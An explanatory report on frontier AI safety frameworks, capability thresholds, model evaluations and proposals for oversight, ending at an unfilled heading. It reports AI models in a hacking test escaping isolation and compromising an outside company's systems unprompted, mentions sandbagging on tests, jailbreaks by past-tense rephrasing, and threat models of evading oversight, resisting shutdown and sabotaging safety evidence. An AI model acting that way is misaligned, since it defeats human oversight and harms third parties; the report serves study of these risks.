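# Frontier AI safety frameworks and proposals for international oversight of the most capable models

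## What frontier safety frameworks are and how they began

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its most capable models for, what protections each ability requires, and when it will hold a model back. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The first frameworks appeared in 2023 as voluntary promises. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to them, and a wider debate has begun over who should oversee the companies that write them.

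Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer. Developers train models instead of programming these skills by hand. They run huge amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculating units, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights, until the network performs well. Nobody specifies in advance everything the finished model will be able to do, so the developer has to find out by testing it. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading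 system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can pay that, which is one reason the policies of a dozen developers matter so much.

### The risks

Most frameworks focus on dangers that could cause very large-scale or irreversible harm. They contain little about familiar abuses of AI, such as unlawful surveillance or faked intimate images.

Nearly all frontier safety frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons. The fear is that a model could replace an expert adviser, allowing many more people to make such weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make these weapons. It is still hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials hinders novices.

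Evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) cites models that, by November 2026, had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

Automated AI research poses a less direct risk. A model that can do the work of expert AI researchers could speed up AI progress, and dangerous new abilities might then arrive before anyone has prepared protections against them. Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes that developers watch for early signs of this acceleration and pause if they see them, unless the protections are already in place.

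Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities this would take. Later events cast some doubt on that judgement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test of hacking skill, run with reduced safeguards, in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI was able to investigate afterwards, so the episode probably falls short of the strict definition of loss of control. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) cites "loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" as one reason for regulation.

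Safety frameworks cover these dangers unevenly. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven cover chemical or biological weapons and eleven cover cyberattacks, but only six cover automated AI research. Only two companies, Naver of South Korea and Elon Musk's xAI, explicitly name loss of control, though Google DeepMind covers the related problem of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that, for loss of control, most companies describe open research directions rather than measures they could apply.

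Ordinary product testing does not catch these dangers. Manufacturers check that a product works as intended and does not break in normal use. A model could pass such tests and still coach a novice through making a pathogen, because doing so draws on the same knowledge of biology that makes it useful to medical researchers. Testers also cannot try every use of a system that accepts any request in any wording. Researchers have bypassed models' safety training just by rephrasing a harmful question in the past tense.

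Other dangerous industries made up for the limits of testing by learning from accidents, which is largely how aviation became safe. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why that approach may fail for frontier AI. Some accidents could be global or irreversible. Abilities can improve faster than safeguards. A model might perform below its ability on tests, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Competition also rewards the company that ships first, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who never bought the product.

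### The if-then commitment

If developers cannot rely on learning from accidents, they have to decide what they will do before a dangerous ability exists. Most frameworks do this with a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from an American think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if it needs time to build them.

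In the primer's example, a model can advise a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must keep the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

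Both protections are necessary. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get past the refusal. Even if developers could prevent every jailbreak, a thief with a copy of the weights could still train the model to stop refusing.

People who expect a dangerous ability to appear next year can sign up to the scheme, and so can people who think it is decades away or will never come. This is because the scheme requires little more than testing until the ability appears, and protections once it does. Its weak point is the tests. If they miss the ability, the promised protections never take effect, and if they are too sensitive, they hold up harmless models. METR acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that avoid both errors.

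Most developers follow five steps. They name a risk and trace how a model might contribute to it. They set a capability threshold, a described level of ability that obliges them to act. They test their models, typically before release and often during training and after release. When a model reaches or comes close to the threshold, they apply safeguards: better protection of the weights, and filters, monitoring or restrictions on who may use the model. Finally, they judge whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is low enough to go ahead. This process led to the extra safeguards of 2025. The developers could not show that their models were below the threshold for weapons assistance, so they acted as if the models had crossed it.

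METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each element in December 2025:

| Step | Element | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Test | A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Test | An effort to bring out the model's full ability | 7 |
| Apply safeguards | Protection of the weights | 11 |
| Apply safeguards | Limits on dangerous use | 12 |
| Decide | Conditions for halting release | 9 |
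| Decide | Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Every company promises safeguards of some kind, but a third don't specify any conditions under which they would stop developing a model. This count is based only on whether an element is present, so a vague commitment counts the same as a firm one.

### From METR's proposal to the Seoul summit

METR, then called ARC Evals, worked out the idea in 2023 in consultation with companies and published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September. It proposed that each developer specify the level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous. METR thought a good policy needed limits, protections, evaluation, a planned response (including readiness to pause) and accountability, so that outsiders could check whether the company had kept its word.

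Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause the scaling of its models or delay their release whenever its technical progress outpaced its safety procedures. The policy arranged risks in "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. In an approach it called "building the airplane while flying it", Anthropic defined only the level of its current models and the next one up, and committed to defining the fourth level before its models reached the third.

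Others soon followed. Six companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, published their safety policies before the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year, grading each risk from low to critical and ruling out the release of any model that still scored above medium after safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, described critical levels of ability but left the safeguards for each level to be chosen case by case.

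METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it saw that they might even backfire if careful companies slowed down while careless ones continued. It therefore proposed an escape clause. A developer that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had exhausted other means of preventing it, including pressing hard for regulation, might in some scenarios continue its own work. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities openly that this work was no longer safe. The clause is realistic, but it makes one company's promise to stop depend on what its competitors do. Rules that bind all companies would remove that difficulty, and much of the later case for regulation starts from this argument.

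At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the competitors joined a single agreement, which was still voluntary. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes the large American developers, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai in China.

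Each company agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories were to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before release. They were to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", explain how they had chosen them, and say how they would keep risks below them. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to assign people and resources to the work, report publicly on its progress, and explain outsiders' role in it.

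The list is demanding, but the companies kept the most important decisions for themselves. They set their own thresholds, with advice from governments only "as appropriate". They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why, and the text contains no penalty for breaking a promise. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement on the day and added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

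Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 twelve of them had a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The number of published frameworks has probably risen since, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish one. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the international ones.

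Having a framework does not guarantee good practice. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to Mistral, DeepSeek, and xAI, although xAI had published a framework. Companies also revise their frameworks, so any statement about what a company has promised needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026. The current one, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

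### Company, state and treaty

People now argue over oversight at three levels. At the company level, they disagree about how far developers can police themselves and one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

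Governments can legally require safety practices that companies could otherwise only promise to follow. Ziosi notes that California's law, SB 53, has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies some power to check them. Microsoft wants to go further, and in December 2026 it called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

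But a national law applies only within that country's borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell it in another, the harm may fall in a third, and developers can move to wherever the rules are lightest. This has led to interest in agreements between states, which METR had already mentioned in 2023 as a possible later stage. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) reported that governments at Seoul, with China taking part, recognised that an AI system able "to evade human oversight" could pose severe risks. OpenAI now asks for international collaboration to keep safety work in step with capabilities. *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) reported that China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks in September 2026, ahead of talks between China and the United States.

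## How companies define the capabilities that trigger action

Companies and governments both have to decide when a model is too dangerous to handle like an ordinary product. Companies have written most of the definitions so far, and the wording matters because two developers can both promise to act on biological weapons while having quite different models in mind.

The Anthropic thresholds below come from version 3.4 of its policy, which the company still listed as the latest on 2 December 2026. The OpenAI thresholds come from version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025, which it appeared not to have replaced by early December 2026. The other companies' definitions come from METR's December 2025 compilation, and some of those companies may have revised their texts since.

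### Uplift

Thresholds for weapons mostly depend on uplift, the help a model gives beyond what people can already get. A model gives almost no uplift by repeating a textbook, even if the answer looks alarming, but it may give a lot if it can work out why someone's laboratory procedure keeps failing, because that used to take an experienced colleague.

Suppose that 2 novices in 100 can finish a procedure with a search engine and 10 in 100 can finish it with a model's help. The uplift is eight percentage points, or a fivefold increase. Whether that meets a company's threshold is a matter of interpretation, because Anthropic's threshold covers models that "significantly help" people make weapons, OpenAI's covers "meaningful" assistance, and neither company attaches a number to either term.

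Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. For novices, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI.

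Fixing the baseline in the past helps developers catch risk that builds up gradually. If they instead compared each model with the one before it, every release might add only a little, and the public could end up with a dangerous tool although no single model had crossed the threshold. But a fixed baseline is of little use in judging what a company would achieve by holding back a model when a rival already offers the same help. OpenAI's internal safety advisers therefore also consider rivals' releases when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

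### The thresholds compared

The table covers the main thresholds of four companies. For Anthropic, the last column lists what the company itself plans to do. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Risk area | Company and level | What the model must be able to do | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Anthropic: non-novel chemical/biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters, access controls, continual testing for jailbreaks, stronger security |
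| Known weapons | OpenAI: High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Known weapons | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Measures to reduce the risk |
| Known and new weapons | Meta: critical | Uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, such as unskilled groups carrying out complex laboratory work | An end to development if Meta cannot reduce the risk |
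| New weapons | Anthropic: novel chemical/biological weapons | Stand in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to create a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Similar protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
| New weapons | OpenAI: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineer a biological threat from start to finish without a human | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
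| Cyberattacks | OpenAI: High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Strong security, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI: Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
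| AI research | OpenAI: High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security |
| AI research | OpenAI: Critical | Fully automate AI research | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| AI research | Anthropic: automated R&D | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review |
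| Misaligned AI | Anthropic: high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Published reports on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk |

The same level name can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft also uses "high" and "critical", according to METR, and its "high" level for weapons is close to OpenAI's High: it includes meaningful help to someone with a science education in making a known weapon. But Microsoft rates a model "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon, while OpenAI reserves its top level for new threats and for production without human help. Amazon has a single set of "critical" thresholds, which include a model's ability to guide malicious actors in developing weapons, and applies safeguards when a model crosses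 one.

xAI takes a different approach and sets numerical thresholds based largely on benchmarks, which are standard tests with scores. A score is easier to check than a phrase like "meaningful assistance", though it is only useful if the benchmark tracks the danger. METR found conditions for halting release in both xAI's and Amazon's frameworks, but no conditions for halting development.

METR's comparison contains no thresholds from mainland China, where Zhipu AI, for one, had yet to publish a framework.

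Anthropic's earlier policies tied each level of capability to safeguards that the company had to have in place before going further, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own industry recommendation. For new weapons, it recommends protections that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to bypass reliably, but it commits itself only to protections at least as strong as those it already uses for known weapons.

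The definitions for AI research are the most precise and differ the most from one another. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years otherwise would. In its example, developers normally train with three times more computing power each year and use it three times more efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so a model that produced that gain in one year would have doubled the pace. Anthropic compares the pace with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automation caused much of the change. Anthropic spelled this out in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the old wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. That would be a lower bar, since doubling research effort does not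 necessarily double progress.

OpenAI's Critical level requires either a research agent better than any human or a much larger acceleration, with a generation of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasting several months. Anthropic would therefore probably have to act earlier if speed were the only test. OpenAI itself calls the speed test a "lagging indicator". By the time a company has observed several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate, much of what the threshold was meant to anticipate will already have happened.

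On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, one of the top levels in its Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in any category. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Version 2 contains no safeguards for Critical models, only a promise to halt development until OpenAI has specified some, and the company had expected to update it before any model reached that level. Instead, OpenAI described the safeguards in the September announcement, judged them sufficient, and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

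### Risks that some frameworks leave out

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, when it introduced five conditions for the capabilities it tracks most closely. The potential harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify and now handles it through its rules on political uses of its products and investigations of misuse. A slow loss of trust in elections would fail these conditions almost regardless of how much damage it did, so OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion is only weak evidence that manipulation is a minor risk. Google DeepMind and the chip company NVIDIA both include manipulation in their frameworks. METR does not list it among the risks that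 Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI covered in December 2025.

Coverage of loss of control has grown since that comparison. Anthropic now has a separate threshold for misaligned AI. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. Because the threshold depends partly on how people use a model, the same model might cross it in an AI laboratory but not in a customer service department. Anthropic thinks these conditions are most likely to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence about their safety.

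OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places several related abilities in "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. These include a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, to copy itself while resisting shutdown, and to undermine safeguards. These abilities can still affect a decision. For example, if a model has reached High in a tracked category such as cyberattacks, OpenAI also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. According to METR's list, Meta and Amazon do not cover loss of control, and Meta also leaves out automated AI research.

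Nuclear weapons have become less prominent in company frameworks. OpenAI moved them to its research categories because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and building a bomb still requires fissile material and specialised equipment. Anthropic's weapons threshold covered nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025, but its current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons.

### OpenAI's second framework

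OpenAI has had two frameworks in force since 28 May 2026. The newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to meet legal requirements. It serves as the safety framework that California requires and as the public summary of the one OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

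The two frameworks overlap heavily. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, the legal framework has three tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. But the legal framework starts from a much lower level of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers manipulation and loss of control. At the top tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can evade control without its overseers reliably noticing. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

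OpenAI's published framework has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand, which is reasonable for influence campaigns, since a single message from one may look like ordinary political writing. But the European code requires measurable tiers for every risk that a company identifies, and METR quotes a further requirement that there be at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The framework does not meet the first requirement for manipulation. Astra's rating raises a similar problem for cyberattacks. Astra met the definition of Critical, which is the highest tier, so OpenAI will need to add another unless it has done so since May.

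### From capability to risk

All these thresholds are based on what a model can do. A risk threshold instead sets how much expected harm is tolerable, given its likelihood and severity. A model that could guide someone through making a weapon has the same ability on an isolated computer as in an app with a hundred million users, but the risk is much greater in the app.

The figures of 50 deaths and thousands of deaths in OpenAI's frameworks define how bad an event must be to count. They aren't risk thresholds, because they don't set the probability of such an event that OpenAI would accept. Google DeepMind's weapons level is closer to a risk threshold because its definition refers to expected harm, though it contains no figure.

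The companies promised at Seoul to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, but most of them then set thresholds for capabilities. They did so mainly because a developer can test a model's capabilities, while the risk also depends on how many people want to attack, what materials they can obtain, how well the safeguards hold and how quickly the police respond. Microsoft argues that its descriptive thresholds are more flexible while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. The European code also accepts tiers based on capabilities and lets companies decide whether to add estimates of risk.

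A calculation with invented figures illustrates the difference. Suppose that 200 groups a year attempt a catastrophic attack, each with a 0.01% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. A model that raises each group's chance to 0.1% raises the expected number to 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If the most that can be tolerated is 0.05 expected successes a year, each group's chance can be no higher than 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025, or 0.025%. That is two and a half times the original chance, so the model's tenfold increase exceeds the limit.

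Safeguards can lower the expected number of successes without making the model less capable. If filters prevent nine groups in ten from getting the model's help, 20 groups have a 0.1% chance of success and the other 180 still have 0.01%, which gives 0.02 + 0.018 = 0.038 expected successes a year. That is within the limit, although the model remains above any capability threshold it had crossed.

The inputs for this calculation are not available. Groups that plan such attacks hide, and many probably give up before anyone notices them, so the number of groups might be 20 or 2,000. With 20 groups, the model leads to an expected 0.02 successes a year and needs no safeguards to stay within the limit. With 2,000, the expected number is already 0.2 a year without the model. More groups might also try because the model exists.

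The original chance of success is no easier to measure, since at 0.02 successes a year researchers would wait fifty years on average for a single case. Developers can gather some evidence on how much a model improves that chance by comparing how people perform parts of the work with and without it, but nobody can run the whole attack as an experiment. Developers can also test the filters, though attackers adapt. Experiments cannot settle the tolerable level, because it is a judgement about how much danger the benefits of AI justify.

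### The case for numerical limits

Regulators in other industries do set numerical risk targets. American and European aviation regulators expect any system failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of about one core-damage accident per reactor every ten thousand years.

One argument for publishing a limit on acceptable risk from AI is that it would expose companies' judgements to criticism. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but whoever applies that phrase has to decide how much risk is acceptable and doesn't have to tell anyone what they decided. A published risk limit would also account for scale. Expected harm rises when the number of would-be attackers doubles, or when five companies release equally dangerous models instead of one, but a capability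 threshold stays the same.

Developers reply that they cannot yet produce reliable numbers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use, as something to work towards. It says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Anthropic similarly writes that it cannot specify in much detail in advance which tests will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold, so it asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what counts as one, and says the best solution would probably be for third parties to judge the arguments.

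A single precise figure for the risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe is hard to justify. Aircraft engineers can count how often parts fail over millions of flight hours, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted catastrophes. A new airliner also works much like the last one, while a new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw described AI risk management as immature, with few quantitative benchmarks.

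The lack of data is a weaker argument against giving a rough estimate. Even a hundredfold range would let outsiders see whether a company's decision depended on there being 20 groups of attackers or 2,000. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. It says the risk reports it introduced in February 2026 quantify risk across all its deployed models. The lack of data also has no bearing on who should choose the tolerable level of risk. Governments could set that level, as they do for aircraft and reactors, and leave developers to argue that their models stay within it.

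## How tests show whether a model has crossed a threshold

Developers cannot test most thresholds directly, so they test skills that an attacker would need and infer from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold. They usually publish the results in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model that reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks in September. OpenAI also assessed the model for biological risk, but the evidence was much less direct than for cyberattacks.

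### Choosing tasks that stand in for the danger

An assessment starts with a theory of what currently stops attackers. OpenAI's theory is that novices trying to make a known biological weapon mostly lack practical laboratory skill, such as working out why a procedure failed. The company therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory work and compared its scores with "indicative thresholds" based on how well experts do.

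| Test | Questions | Experts who set the baseline | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 60 | Not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

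The virology questions are hard even for specialists, who averaged 22%. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

These tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. If every attacker needs a certain skill and the model lacks it, the model probably can't guide a novice through a whole attack. But a model that has the skill may lack another one, or may give good advice that a novice doesn't have the manual skill to follow. The four tests also gave conflicting results, since Astra beat the expert threshold on unpublished procedures but fell short of it on published ones.

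OpenAI's Critical level covers highly dangerous new threats, and OpenAI assumes that the hard part of creating one is biological design. It used four tests in which a model predicts experimental results. In one, Astra received measurements for about half of several hundred variants of a human protein and had to predict how the others would behave. It scored 0.40, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. Astra also fell short of the thresholds on the other three tests. OpenAI acknowledges that thresholds for such tasks are difficult to set, and it chose most of them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

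The Future of Life Institute examined the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI and found no clear mapping from the thresholds to particular tests. System cards now supply much of that mapping, but a company can change the tests and the pass marks from one model to the next.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. This effort is called elicitation. Testers may give the model software tools, let it reason for longer, or try different instructions. They may also use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

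Repeated attempts can greatly increase a model's chance of success. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Someone trying to break into a computer needs only one success and can usually see whether an attempt worked.

Refusals can hide ability as well. Astra scored 63.3% on the know-how test, equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60 and below the 80% threshold. But it fully or partly refused to answer about 16 of the other questions. OpenAI counted those as correct, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. Leaving them out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both scores are above the threshold, so the result depended on how refusals were counted.

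OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better instructions, further training or longer runs might reveal more. One response is to give outside specialists versions without safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received several versions of OpenAI's next flagship model, including one with no biological safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, and SecureBio chose its own methods. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biological capability.

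SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report. Someone who stole the weights could work on the model for months and retrain it, so even careful elicitation before release probably underestimates what the most determined attackers could get the model to do.

### From automated tests to expert attacks

In cybersecurity, a computer can check much of a model's work. ExploitGym, a public test, has 869 challenges, each based on a known software flaw. The model must turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden code from the target machine. A second AI system checks that the attack used the intended flaw. OpenAI reported a success rate of 42.4% for Astra, up from 30.3% for its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

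Developers can cheaply test every new version of a model on known security flaws. But OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and a high score on known flaws does not show that a model has reached it. OpenAI therefore turned to expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a system as an adversary would.

In a laboratory, its experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to contribute ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also broke through the operating system's defences within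 12 hours, using a previously unknown flaw.

Irregular, a security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

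### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance, which question sets and expert attacks do not. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into groups, give one group the model and another only the baseline tools, and compare how well they do.

Anthropic ran a virology uplift trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, participants who used it averaged 4.3 critical failures in their laboratory protocols, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the still older Opus 4.5. Participants had fewer failures with Opus 4.5 than with its successor, so differences of about one failure may be noise. No participant produced a complete protocol, which is some reassurance about what people could do with Mythos Preview at the time, though a group with more time or skill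 might have finished one.

Uplift trials also need many people when success is rare. Suppose again that 2% of novices can finish a procedure without the model and 10% can with it. With 20 people in each group, researchers should expect zero or one success in the first group and two in the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They would need roughly 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial that size is slow and expensive if each volunteer needs weeks of supervised laboratory work, and new models appear every few months. Volunteers are also likely to be less motivated than real attackers.

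### Ruling a threshold in or out

At the end of an assessment, the developer must use this evidence to reach one of three verdicts. The tests may show that the model has crossed the threshold (ruled in) or that it has not (ruled out). If they show neither, the developer "cannot rule out" the capability and, under a cautious policy, acts as if the model had it.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on recent tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By September, it had concluded that Astra had them. OpenAI could reach a definite conclusion because a cyber test can very closely resemble a real attack. Breaking into a browser takes the same skill in a laboratory as it does elsewhere.

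The rating still required some judgement. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but the two expert-led successes it described in detail involved one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results also suggest a somewhat less capable model. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited these facts, so the rating is fairly good evidence that OpenAI applied its definition cautiously.

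As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because the model exceeded three of the four indicative thresholds. It says laboratory trials with people might eventually change this conclusion. OpenAI ruled out Critical because Astra reached none of the four thresholds for biological design, but that conclusion depends on those thresholds being sound, and they are still provisional.

Anthropic reached a similar split verdict in September. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Three months earlier, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had reached the same verdict on new weapons but called it much less clear than for previous models. It thought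 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore remain below a threshold and still seriously help the kind of attackers the threshold concerns.

### Early-warning levels

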